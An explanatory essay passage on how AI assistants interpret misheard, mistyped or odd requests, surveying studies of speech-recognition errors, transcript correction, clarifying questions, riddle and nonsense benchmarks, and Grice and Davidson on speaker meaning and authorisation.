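The assistant also tends to receive less evidence than the recogniser had. The recogniser compares many possible words, and it can return a list of its best guesses or a confidence score for each word. In the simplest arrangement, though, the language model gets only the top guess as plain text, so a "fifty" that scored far above the alternatives looks the same as one that barely beat "fifteen".

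Fortunately, an assistant doesn't always need the exact words. Kim and colleagues start from this formula:

P(intention | transcript) = Σ P(intention, sentence | transcript)

The sum covers every sentence the user might have said. "Brighten the light" and "brighten the lights" both add to the probability of the same intention, so an assistant can be sure what to do without knowing the exact wording. Nobody can add up all possible sentences, so the researchers keep only the term for the sentence the user actually said. They train a model on pairs of correct and faulty transcripts, and after training it requires only the faulty transcript as input.

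They tested this on requests whose transcripts had a word error rate of 56%. A model trained only on correct text identified 51% of the intentions. Training on faulty transcripts raised this to 71%, and the paired method raised it to 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on typical recognition errors, which gives the model something like a noise model.

### Transcribing first or taking in the audio

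A cascade is a speech recogniser followed by a language model. The alternative is a single model that takes audio directly. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. Their cascades combined the recogniser Whisper large-v3 with a Qwen2.5 language model, and the audio models were Qwen2.5-Omni models of matching size. They trained both kinds on written requests paired with the correct action, then tested them on recordings mixed with babble, the sound of several other people talking.

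The table gives scores out of 100 for the larger models, which have 7 billion parameters. In the noisy condition, the babble was as loud as the user.

| Task | Audio model, no babble | Cascade, no babble | Audio model, loud babble | Cascade, loud babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple home commands, every part correct | 99.3 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| Varied requests, type of request | 86.0 | 82.0 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
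| Varied requests, details such as dates | 65.1 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| Commands for a commercial product, every part correct | 90.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

The audio model did better throughout, but loud babble hurt both systems by far more than the gap between them. Results for the smaller models were less consistent. Without babble, the small cascade did slightly better on the product commands, and with moderate or loud babble it was about level with the audio model on details.

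In some of the cascade's mistakes, a transcription error changed the action. When a user said "Heat down", the recogniser produced "Feet down", and the language model tried to deactivate the feet. The recogniser also transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness" as "turn off this room privately", and the language model switched off privacy mode. The audio model handled both requests correctly.

A noisy-channel listener could probably have recovered "Heat down" from the transcript alone, since "feet" sounds like "heat" and people don't ask a smart home to lower its feet. But Choi and colleagues had trained the cascade's language model only on clean text. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that training on faulty transcripts would have helped, so the comparison may understate how well a cascade can perform.

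The audio model made a different kind of mistake. When a user asked for rap music, it chose rock, while the cascade's recogniser transcribed the request correctly and the cascade chose rap. Choi and colleagues suggest that such models may identify the general request but have trouble with exact words. This kind of error is also harder to trace, because there is no transcript for a user or developer to check. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) say in *Proactive for Uncertainty* that cascades remain popular in industry mainly because people can check the recogniser's output.

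The comparison covers one family of models, with a single training run for each, and the researchers added the babble artificially, so it can't show which design is better in general.

### Correcting the transcript

A developer who keeps the cascade can ask a language model to correct the transcript before anything acts on it. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Mandarin transcripts with DeepSeek-V2 and a plain instruction to output only the corrected text. The character error rate, which is the word error rate counted in characters, rose from 5.1% to 53.1%. Most of the errors were text that the model had added.

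In one of their English examples, the model mistook the transcript "where is the nist hotel" for a request to itself and replied that it couldn't answer the question. In other failures, it continued a story, returned nothing, or rewrote the speaker's grammar.

The researchers then added safeguards one at a time:

| Procedure | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06% |
| Plain instruction to correct | 53.10% |
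| First decide whether the sentence contains an error | 8.19% |
| Also locate the word, consider its pronunciation, list alternatives and choose one | 7.05% |
| Also try again when not confident in the result | 4.89% |
| Also check the reasoning and format, and keep the original if the check fails | 4.69% |

Deciding whether there was an error at all made by far the biggest difference. With every safeguard, the result was about 7% better than with no correction. GPT-4o did better with the same procedure, cutting the error rate on one set of transcripts from 5.17% to 4.06%. Even with every safeguard, DeepSeek-V2 completely fixed 383 faulty sentences but introduced errors into 98 correct ones.

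*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, working without the audio, introduced errors into 13–32% of the transcripts that were already correct. The overall word error rate doesn't reveal this damage because successful repairs elsewhere offset it.

Suppose a recogniser gets 80 of 100 requests right. A corrector that spoils 13% of those ruins about ten, so it has to fix more than half of the 20 faulty requests to break even. Even then, the users whose correct requests it spoiled would be worse off, which is hard to justify to them.

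Giving the corrector the audio reduced the damage from a model that changed too much and helped a model that changed too little fix more errors.

A corrector's instructions may also limit what it changes. Under the prompt in *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations* (2026), the model should leave the transcript unchanged if it contains no clear error, and keep the original word if the context provides too little evidence. These instructions in effect favor the literal reading. The model should also focus on names and numbers, among other things, but as with typing errors, context is often not enough to determine which name or number the user meant.

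Giving the assistant more of the recogniser's guesses doesn't solve this either. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) gave a language model the five best guesses for each utterance in a set of meeting recordings. The model removed 6% of the word errors. Even a perfect choice among the five would have removed only 28%, so for most errors the assistant needs new evidence.

### Asking the speaker to repeat

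The obvious way to get new evidence is to ask the speaker. Parashar and colleagues built a system called PARDON that runs alongside the recogniser and asks people to repeat selected parts of what they said. Its main component estimates, for each word or piece of a word, how likely a clearer repetition is to fix an error there.

To train the scorer, the researchers used conversations recorded simultaneously by a distant microphone and one close to the speaker. The same recogniser transcribed both recordings. Where the transcripts differed, the researchers treated the distant one as containing a fixable error. They did not count mistakes that appeared in both, such as choosing the wrong one of two words that sound identical, because interrupting to ask the speaker to repeat the words would probably produce the same mistake again.

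The scorer's estimates give the expected number of errors that a repetition would fix at each point:

expected fixes = *e* × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × *ℓ*]

Here *e* is the probability of a fixable error, *d* is the probability that such an error consists of missing words, and *ℓ* is the estimated number of missing words. If *e* is 0.6, *d* is 0.5 and *ℓ* is 3, a repetition should fix 1.2 errors on average.

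PARDON subtracts a cost for each word the speaker would have to repeat and adds up the results over neighboring words. It interrupts only if the total is at least the cost of an interruption. Suppose repeating a word costs 0.4 and an interruption costs 1. Three neighboring words with expected fixes of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.7 give a total of 1.6, so the system asks. A single word with 0.9 gives only 0.5, so it stays silent. (These numbers are invented.)

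The system quotes up to two words on either side of the doubtful stretch and asks what came between them. If the stretch is at the beginning, the system quotes only what follows. In one example, the recogniser produced "We have the number buttons, I guess." The system asked, "What did you say before 'the number'?" The reply was "Leave out", and a language model replaced "We have" with those words, which reversed the meaning. The language model can change only the stretch that the question covered, so it can't introduce errors elsewhere in the transcript.

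PARDON reduced the word error rate by up to 24% relative to the original rate. In the meeting recordings, where the original rate was 30%, it removed 23% of the errors when a synthetic voice gave the replies and 16% when the replies came from the close microphone. At a dinner party, where the original rate was 64%, it removed 18% and 13%, respectively. By comparison, running noise-reduction software on the distant recordings made the transcripts slightly worse.

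These gains required roughly five interruptions per minute of speech in the meetings, which few people would tolerate. With only one or two a minute, PARDON did about as well as the language model that chose among the recogniser's guesses without asking anything. At a setting where 70% of its flags were correct, the scorer found only a third of the fixable errors in the meetings. That was still better than the other methods, and on another set of meetings it found 52% more than the best of them.

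Several examples show how a question can fail:

- A speaker said "For I yeah the whistle", but the transcript had only "The whistle". The recogniser turned the repetition into "For hell yeah, the whistle", and the language model left the original transcript unchanged.
- A speaker listed "subtitles" and "buttons", and the recogniser missed both words. It got them right in the repetition, but the language model left them out of the corrected sentence.
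- The recogniser correctly transcribed "there something like that". The system asked for a repetition anyway, received "There's something like that", and replaced the correct words.

No real person answered PARDON's questions. The replies repeated the original words, and these failures still arose. Real speakers might paraphrase, answer only part of the question or lose patience.

Repeating a request helps most when any errors in the second transcript are independent of those in the first. If passing noise makes a recogniser turn "fifteen" into "fifty" one time in twenty, as in the timer example, it will do so twice in a row only one time in 400. If the user's accent causes the error, the second "fifty" may add almost no information. Parashar and colleagues also warn that speakers with accents underrepresented in the training data may face more interruptions, though they did not measure this.

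### Matching the question to the cause

Peng and colleagues try to identify the cause of an error before asking about it. Their system looks for three kinds:

- In a *perception error*, noise or a poor connection has damaged the sound. The system asks the user to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter.
- In a *comprehension error*, the sound is clear but the recogniser has trouble with the word or accent. The system asks about the meaning or asks the user to spell the word.
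- In a *deletion error*, the recogniser has missed words altogether, and the system asks about the gap.

If a word shows signs of both a perception and a comprehension error, the system treats it as a comprehension error, because repeating an unfamiliar word is unlikely to help.

Confidence scores are a poor substitute for this diagnosis. A missing word has no score, and a recogniser can give a wrong word a high score when the audio is clear. On clear recordings of financial calls, a confidence measure caught 24% of the wrong words and the new detector caught 58%. Both wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct words. On accented English, the figures were 13% and 39%. But the confidence measure did better on one small set of synthetic speech.

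The researchers let GPT-5.2 ask up to three rounds of questions, with GPT-5.2 also playing the user. They compared the results with a single correction in which GPT-5.2 used the recogniser's best guesses but asked no questions.

| Recordings | Original word error rate | Correction without asking | After questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly read news | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
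| Financial calls with added noise | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |

The questions were useful for accented and noisy speech, where the correct words were often missing from the recogniser's guesses. On clearly read news, they gave no benefit beyond what a language model could provide by itself.

In these tests, a synthetic voice without the speaker's accent gave the replies. When the researchers gave the voice the original speaker's accent, the error rate for Indian-accented English after questions rose from 4.72% to 5.15%. About a third of the benefit had come from replies that were easier to recognise than a real user's would be.

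The clarifying questions also improved the assistant's answers. A model graded the answers at 72 out of 100 when the audio was distorted, 83 after clarification and 85 when the audio was clean. These scores combine two sets of spoken instructions.

In one successful case, a speaker on a financial call said "aggressive gradation" and the recogniser produced "aggressive radiation". Three questions reduced the word error rate of the whole passage from 41.0% to 2.4%. In a failed case, the user said "We were dunzo". The system asked a suitable question and the user correctly spelled out the last word, but the system couldn't use the answer and ended up with the name "Zoe".

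Misidentifying the cause of an error did less harm than missing the error. In the noisy calls, utterances that the system misdiagnosed still improved about 60% as much as those it diagnosed correctly. Errors it didn't flag stayed in the transcript because it never asked about them.

Parashar and colleagues compared PARDON with their own version of Peng and colleagues' detectors. PARDON needed about a quarter less interruption and repetition than the detectors to remove 23% of the errors in the meetings. But Parashar and colleagues left out the detector for comprehension errors, since repetition doesn't fix those, so the comparison doesn't show which system would serve users better overall. PARDON avoids pointless questions about rare names and words that sound the same, but it passes those errors on without a warning.

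### Speech that was never a request

In the cases so far, the user has been talking to the assistant. A device that listens continuously also picks up family conversations, phone calls and television, so its candidate readings have to include the possibility that the speech isn't a request to the assistant.

The prior probability that the speech was not meant for the assistant should be high. Suppose one in 200 utterances in a living room is for the assistant, and the device responds to 95% of these and 2% of the rest. In every thousand utterances, it will respond to about five real requests and about twenty other utterances, so four in five of its responses will be mistakes.

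*Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish real requests from speech or actions that only resemble them. Its benchmark has 2,078 scenes, most of them synthetic and 277 performed by actors. In 447 scenes, someone appears to make a request but the assistant should not respond. The speaker may be talking to another person, joking, reading aloud or abandoning a request halfway, or the voice may come from a television. In one scene a voice asks, "how do i file a claim?", and nothing in the words shows that the question isn't for the assistant.

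The table shows results for scenes with sound but no video. GPT-5.4 received only a transcript with timings and any speaker labels, while the other models received the audio.

| Model | Responded when there was no request | Key information recovered from real requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.4, transcript only | 40.4% | 68.3% |
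| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 55.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 80.7% | 78.0% |

Seed 2.0 Lite was the best at understanding real requests but among the worst at recognising when there was no request. A benchmark containing only real requests would have ranked it first. GPT-5.4 didn't have the audio, yet it gave fewer false responses than 11 of the 14 models that did. It may be a stronger model, but the result shows that having the audio doesn't ensure that a model uses it to work out who is speaking to whom.

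Models had the most trouble when the speech came from the wrong source or was meant for someone else. They were also more likely to respond when the wording resembled a question, command or complaint, and they recovered less information from real requests that users made indirectly, for example by describing a problem. Both suggest that the models rely too much on whether the words look like a request.

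These percentages don't predict how often a device would respond by mistake in an ordinary home. Chen and colleagues removed candidate scenes whose wording alone made it obvious that there was no request. They also asked the models to label scenes, whereas many devices wait for a wake word such as "Alexa" before they treat speech as a request.

A wake word can fail too. In May 2018, AP's *Amazon* (2018) reported that an Amazon Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, had recorded a private conversation in Portland, Oregon, and sent it to an acquaintance in Seattle. The recipient, who worked for the husband, contacted the family to say that he thought their device had been hacked. He had received a recording of them discussing hardwood floors. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* gives Amazon's explanation:

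1. The Echo took a word in the background conversation for "Alexa" and woke up.
2. It took later conversation for a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud, "To whom?" and took more conversation for the name of a contact.
4. It asked whether that name was right and took yet more conversation for the answer "right".

Amazon called this string of events unlikely, but the steps were not independent. Once the Echo had wrongly registered that someone was talking to it, it treated whatever came next as an answer. The couple had apparently not noticed its questions, so silence would have meant nothing and their ordinary talk could only mislead the device.

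The final confirmation was also weak evidence. People often say "right" in conversation, so the Echo could easily pick up the word from a couple who hadn't agreed to anything. Asking the user to repeat the contact's full name before sending would have been a better check, because a couple discussing their floors is much less likely to say it by chance.

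## Reading requests that are received correctly but odd

An assistant can receive a request exactly as the user typed it and still have reason to think something is wrong. Suppose a user opens a conversation by asking "How long should I boil ice?" Ice melts long before it boils, so the question makes little sense as it stands. The user may have made a slip, hold a false belief, be testing the assistant, be joking, or want something unusual and mean the question literally.

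| Explanation | What the user has in mind | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Boiling rice, with the "r" left out | About 15 minutes for white rice |
| False belief | Boiling ice cubes to kill germs before putting them in a drink | The ice would melt, so boil the water first and then freeze it |
| Test or joke | Seeing whether the assistant notices | It will be water by then |
| Unusual wish | Melting ice for drinking water on a winter camping trip | Once it has melted, boil the water for one minute, or three at high altitude |

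A cook who meant to type "rice" doesn't need to be told that ice melts, and a camper who boiled water for 15 minutes would waste fuel. The request is garbled only in the cook's case. In the other three cases the user meant to type "ice", so looking for a likelier wording would lead the assistant away from the right answer.

A request's low plausibility doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3,000 out of ten million requests come from people who want to know how long to boil rice. If one in 500 of them drops the "r", the assistant receives the question about ice six times because of a slip. Suppose it also receives the question three times from people who are testing it or joking, twice from people melting ice for water, and once from someone with a false belief. The question is then very rare, at 12 in ten million, but slips explain only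 half of the cases. Its rarity shows that it needs explaining but doesn't favor any explanation, because all four are rare and only their relative frequencies matter.

Context can change those sizes quickly. Suppose half of the people melting ice have already mentioned that they are camping in snow, and one in a thousand of the others has. If a user has mentioned this, the probability that they want drinking water rises from 17% to 99%.

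### Riddles with the trick removed

False repairs are hard to count in ordinary conversations because nobody records what the user meant. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Riddle Riddle* by writing odd questions with known literal answers. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick.

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. In another riddle, the question is "What do you call a fly without wings?" and the answer is "a walk." In the altered version, the fly has wings, and the answer is "a fly."

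Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The researchers also gave 100 people six questions each, three of them riddles and three altered versions.

| | Original riddles | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

Models looked for a trick in 90.8% of the altered riddles they got wrong. They looked for one less often in the altered riddles (49.7%) than in the originals (82.7%), but the drop was larger for people, from 63.3% to 11.6%.

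Some of the difference may come from the procedure. Each person saw both riddles and altered versions, so someone who had just seen a question with no trick had reason to expect another. The models received each question separately. In the experiments with implausible sentences, people who saw more of these sentences took them literally more often, and the same could have happened here.

The instructions also asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, so a model that suspected a misremembered riddle had little room to answer the question as written and then mention the horse. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the changed word. The results therefore don't establish that the models would make the same mistakes after working through the question.

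### A strong prior or a remembered answer

The riddles are widely available online, so the models may have memorized the answers. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

| Model | Riddles recited almost exactly | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
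| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |

A model's odds of answering correctly rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on the altered version for each standard deviation increase in how well it had memorised the riddle.

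This looks like plain recall, though a noisy-channel listener with a very strong prior would behave much the same way. Someone who has met the cowboy riddle many times and then reads "Monday" may conclude that the writer got the day wrong. The question "How is this possible?" makes a mistake seem more likely, because nobody needs to ask how a person who arrives on Sunday and stays one night can leave on Monday.

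Fascendini and colleagues anticipate the objection that expecting a trick might be rational, since questions that look like riddles nearly always have one. They reply that, whatever the behavior is called, the models didn't check whether the question they were given needed a trick.

I think the number of changed words matters here. Suppose people pose the original cowboy riddle 1,000 times as often as they deliberately pose the Monday version, and one in 200 people who mean the original writes "Monday" by mistake. Mistaken Mondays then outnumber deliberate ones by five to one, and the horse is the better guess. (A user would still want to know that the assistant had changed the day.)

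Other altered versions differ far more from the original. A famous riddle about an echo describes something that speaks without a mouth, hears without ears and has no body. In the altered version, the speaker has a mouth, ears and a body, and the answer is a person. A writer who meant to type the original would have to make at least three separate mistakes to produce the altered version. If each mistake has a probability of one in 200, the chance of all three is one in eight million. Even if the original is 1,000 times as common as the altered version, the literal reading is 8,000 times as likely as the repair.

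So a model that weighed the prior against the noise would often give the trick answer for the cowboy but almost never for the echo. A model that recalled the solution to whichever famous riddle looked similar would get both wrong. The memorisation test can't distinguish between the two, because we would also expect a model that has memorised a riddle to have a strong prior for it. Sorting the mistakes by the number of changed words would be more informative.

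Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are the best evidence that memorisation doesn't have to cause false repairs. The model recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86.0% of the altered versions correctly, compared with 34.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A newer pair of models shows a similar contrast on a single question. In a small personal test, 3h4x (2026, *Claude Fable 5*) altered a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. In the altered version, the bat costs $1.00, so the ball costs 10 cents. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 5 cents in all three runs, and Claude Fable 5 answered 10 cents in all three. Both models avoided two other traps of this kind, so Opus 4.8 didn't always fall back on the familiar answer.

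The answer of 5 cents is hard to justify by assuming the user made a slip. The user would have had to leave out all four words of "more than the ball", and the question makes complete sense without them. People in the sentence experiments seldom assumed that even two words were missing.

### Nonsense that sounds like a question

The opposite failure is to treat a nonsensical request as if it made sense. Suppose a manager asks, "What half-life should we assume for our refund policy?" A half-life is the time a decaying quantity takes to fall by half, and a refund policy doesn't decay. The manager may want to know how soon to review the policy, or may believe that policies have half-lives. Answering "about 18 months" wouldn't help in either case.

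Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2*, published under the name petergpt, tests for this failure with 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a framework with a plausible name or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. All the questions use real terminology, so their vocabulary doesn't reveal that anything is wrong.

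Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each answer:

- *Clear pushback* means that the model rejects the broken premise.
- *Partial challenge* means that it points out problems but still works with the premise.
- *Accepted nonsense* means that it answers as though the question were valid.

The judges agree about 80% of the time. Arena, a site that compares AI models, published results from early 2026 for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table gives the share of clear pushback for some of them, and a result for GPT-5.5 chat that Gostev added in May 2026.

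| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

GPT-5.5 chat partly challenged another 39 questions and accepted 27. It also accepted 27 of the 55 questions in an older, smaller set on general topics. The rate of failure therefore depends a good deal on the kind of nonsense, and none of these percentages measures how often a model would be fooled in ordinary use. The strongest models of late 2026 are also newer than the ones in the table.

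Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. The Claude models then improved, with clear pushback rising from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6. Arena takes this as a sign that developers can train models to detect nonsense. Larger models tend to do better, but size alone doesn't reliably predict the score. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 65 points lower than Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion.

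Every question in the benchmark is nonsense, so a model could get full marks by rejecting everything. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* also argues that the grading rewards clearly refusing to engage as well as detecting nonsense. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would accept a strange but sensible request as written.

The riddle results show that this matters in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score on the altered riddles, but its generation of Claude models did exceptionally well at rejecting nonsense. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on the altered riddles and rejected only 37% of the nonsense. Perhaps some models are more inclined to look for a catch, which helps when there is one but hurts otherwise. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.4 did poorly on both tests.

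### Instructions that are unusual on purpose

Sometimes the user wants something that would normally be a mistake. A teacher may need a paragraph with three misspelled words for a proofreading exercise, and a novelist may want realistic misspellings in a letter from a six-year-old character. An assistant that corrects these errors removes what the user asked for.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of how well models follow such instructions. Its 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. In one item, the model must explain why we stop at red lights in exactly three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. In another, it must answer ten easy questions and get only five right.

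On the English items that required deliberate flaws, scores ranged from 14% for a small Qwen3 model to 88% for o3 with high reasoning. On items that required deliberately wrong answers, o3-mini scored 94% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0%. These models date from 2025, so the range is better evidence of how much models can differ than of what current ones can do.

The researchers blame "cognitive inertia", meaning that training on correct, tidy answers makes it hard for models to produce anything else. If so, many of these failures happen after the model has read the request correctly, so they are not strictly false repairs. A request for two typos does not closely resemble a more likely request, and a model can understand it perfectly and still write two clean sentences. Counting typos is also difficult. The user gets the same unwanted correction whether or not the assistant misread the request,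 but a better noise model would help only if it had.

The items also test whether a model can make new mistakes, which is different from preserving a user's own. Someone who asks an assistant to type up a child's story exactly as written needs it to leave "elefant" misspelled. The researchers don't claim that their instructions are useful in practice, and compare them to IQ test questions.

### When more reasoning helps

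Another type of item in *Inverse IFEval* contains a broken question. One item describes two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks how many they assemble in total in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the choices run from 1,516 to 1,519. The model should point out that none is correct.

Reasoning can have opposite effects on two kinds of odd request, these items and the deliberate flaws. The table gives the scores of two Qwen3 models, each in a version that reasons before answering and one that doesn't.

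| Model and version | Broken questions, English | Deliberate flaws, English | Broken questions, Chinese | Deliberate flaws, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 34.8% | 35.7% | 45.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 5.9% | 56.6% | 17.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 27.0% | 14.0% | 34.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 11.1% | 47.3% | 17.8% | 61.2% |

With reasoning, both models got much better at following strange instructions but worse at noticing that a question had no valid answer. The overall scores don't show that decline because they rise with reasoning.

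BullshitBench shows a similar problem. Turning on reasoning made several families of models less likely to reject nonsense, though Anthropic's models were mostly an exception. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra effort to construct an answer instead of questioning the premise. This would also fit the Qwen3 results, because a model can plan where to put six typos by solving the problem as given, but the television question requires it to say that the choices are wrong.

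Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. GPT-5 with high reasoning recognised 60% of the broken English questions and o3-mini recognised 63%, both near the top. The effect may depend on whether a model's training included questions with no good answer. For the altered riddles, reasoning could plausibly help a model notice "Monday" or construct a more elaborate trick, and the riddle study can't show which.

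### Cues that separate the explanations

The main sign of a slip is a short edit distance, meaning that few edits separate the request from a likelier one. "Ice" is one letter from "rice". But an assistant should also check how the supposed error affects the rest of the request. In one of the riddles, someone takes away 7 of 10 peaches and you have 7 left. In the altered version they take away 3, which does leave 7. A random slip would rarely make the subtraction correct, so the writer probably chose the number deliberately.

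Repetition is evidence against a random slip, because independent slips would rarely turn "rice" into "ice" three times in one message. If a user gets an answer about rice and replies "No, ice", that is even stronger evidence that they meant ice. But repetition does little to distinguish between the other explanations, since someone who wrongly believes that ice can survive boiling will also type "ice" every time. Autocorrect can also produce a repeated error by changing the same word each time.

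Context can point to any of the four. An open recipe for risotto suggests the user means rice, and a message about running out of water on a glacier suggests the user is camping. If the user has been trying riddles all afternoon, another odd question is probably a test. An assistant that has just seen one riddle with its trick removed should be more willing to take the next one literally, as the people in the riddle study could have done.

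A stated purpose is often even more useful, because the assistant can check whether the literal request would achieve it. If a user wants to boil ice for drinking water because the stream is frozen, the request makes sense and the user probably means it. If the user wants to keep drinks cold, boiling ice won't help. Boiling rice won't either, so a typo doesn't explain the request, and the user either has a false belief or is joking. The assistant may not need to decide which. It can explain that the ice would melt and suggest boiling the water before freezing it, which helps a sincere user get cold drinks and shows a joking user that the assistant noticed the oddity.

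## Following the words or the inferred intention

A user types "Send the contract to Dana" but means Dan, and both people are in the user's contacts. The assistant suspects a mistake because the user and Dan have been discussing the contract all morning. Even if the assistant is right about what the user wants, the user may not have authorised it to send the contract to Dan, because the request names only Dana.

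A request might authorise exactly what its words literally mean, as a signed order form does, or it might authorise what the user meant, with the words only as evidence of that. The philosophers Paul Grice and Donald Davidson strongly support the second view, although both were explaining how people understand one another, not what a hearer is permitted to do.

### What the speaker meant

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes the standard meaning of a sign from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. On Grice's account, speakers mean something by an utterance if they intend it to affect the hearer partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. In one of Grice's examples, a host wants a greedy visitor to leave. Pointing to the door means "leave", since the host relies on the visitor recognizing that wish. Throwing a pound note out of the window may also get rid of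 him, but it doesn't mean "leave", because it works even if he never sees its purpose.

Grice adds that the effect must be within the hearer's control, so that recognising the intention gives the hearer a reason to act and doesn't simply cause the action. The hearer of a request can therefore see what the speaker wants and still check before doing it.

What a speaker wants often differs from the standard meaning of the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) points out that someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes the door instead of answering "Yes". Grice explained such cases by assuming that the two people are cooperating. The hearer works out what the speaker must have meant for the remark to serve their shared purpose.

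For Grice, only a speaker's primary intention counts towards what they mean, not everything they hope will follow. Suppose a user types "send Dana the contract" but means Dan, with whom they hope to close a deal by Friday. That hope may help the assistant see that "Dana" is a slip, but it isn't part of the request, so it doesn't authorise the assistant to phone Dan and hurry him along.

Grice's definition fits indirect requests better than slips, because it starts from an utterance the speaker chose, and the user didn't choose "Dana". Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* deals with errors directly, mainly malapropisms, in which someone uses a word that sounds like the right one, as in "Lead the way and we'll precede". Davidson suggests that slips of the tongue and garbled sentences may belong in the same category.

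Hearers usually understand malapropisms without difficulty. In Davidson's explanation, they notice the error because the standard meaning is absurd, and they find the right word because it sounds similar. This is noisy-channel inference, in which an absurd meaning has a low prior and similar-sounding words are likely to be confused.

Davidson says a hearer starts with a "prior theory" of how to interpret the speaker and adjusts it into a "passing theory" that fits what the speaker actually says. (A prior theory covers what the speaker's words mean, so it differs from the prior in the formula.) When Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, says "a nice derangement of epitaphs", she means a nice arrangement of epithets. A hearer understands her by adopting a passing theory in which "epitaphs" means epithets, and Davidson holds that this is what her word literally means on that occasion.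 Communication succeeds when speaker and hearer share a passing theory, even if it disagrees with the dictionary.

Speakers can't mean just anything, though. Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument". Davidson argues that Humpty Dumpty can't mean this, because he knows Alice has no way of working it out.

An assistant that hadn't seen the morning's conversation would be in much the same position as Alice when it read "Dana". The user, believing they typed "Dan", expects it to understand, but sending a contract to Dana is not absurd and nothing points to anyone else. Davidson's account therefore helps most with errors that sound ridiculous and least with plausible ones, which are the most likely to send a document to the wrong person. It also gives the standard meaning more weight between strangers. Davidson notes that someone ordering coffee or directing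 a taxi driver can often do no better than assume the hearer will interpret the words in the standard way. An assistant with no record of a user is in a similar position.

Davidson considers it unimportant who made a mistake, or whether anyone did, when the aim is to understand a speaker. But it matters a great deal when an assistant acts on a request. If the contract reaches the wrong person, the mistake is the user's if they typed the wrong name and the assistant's if it changed a correct one.

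### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that models should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. But they should never pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant can suggest how to approach the peer but must not message them on its own initiative. Grice's limit gives the same result, since the user wants the trouble to end but has asked only for advice.

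When the intent is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that works under different readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. The instructions are stricter for actions. If a user may have forgotten a "not", or gives contradictory information that suggests a typing mistake, the assistant should lean toward asking before it does anything that could have serious consequences.

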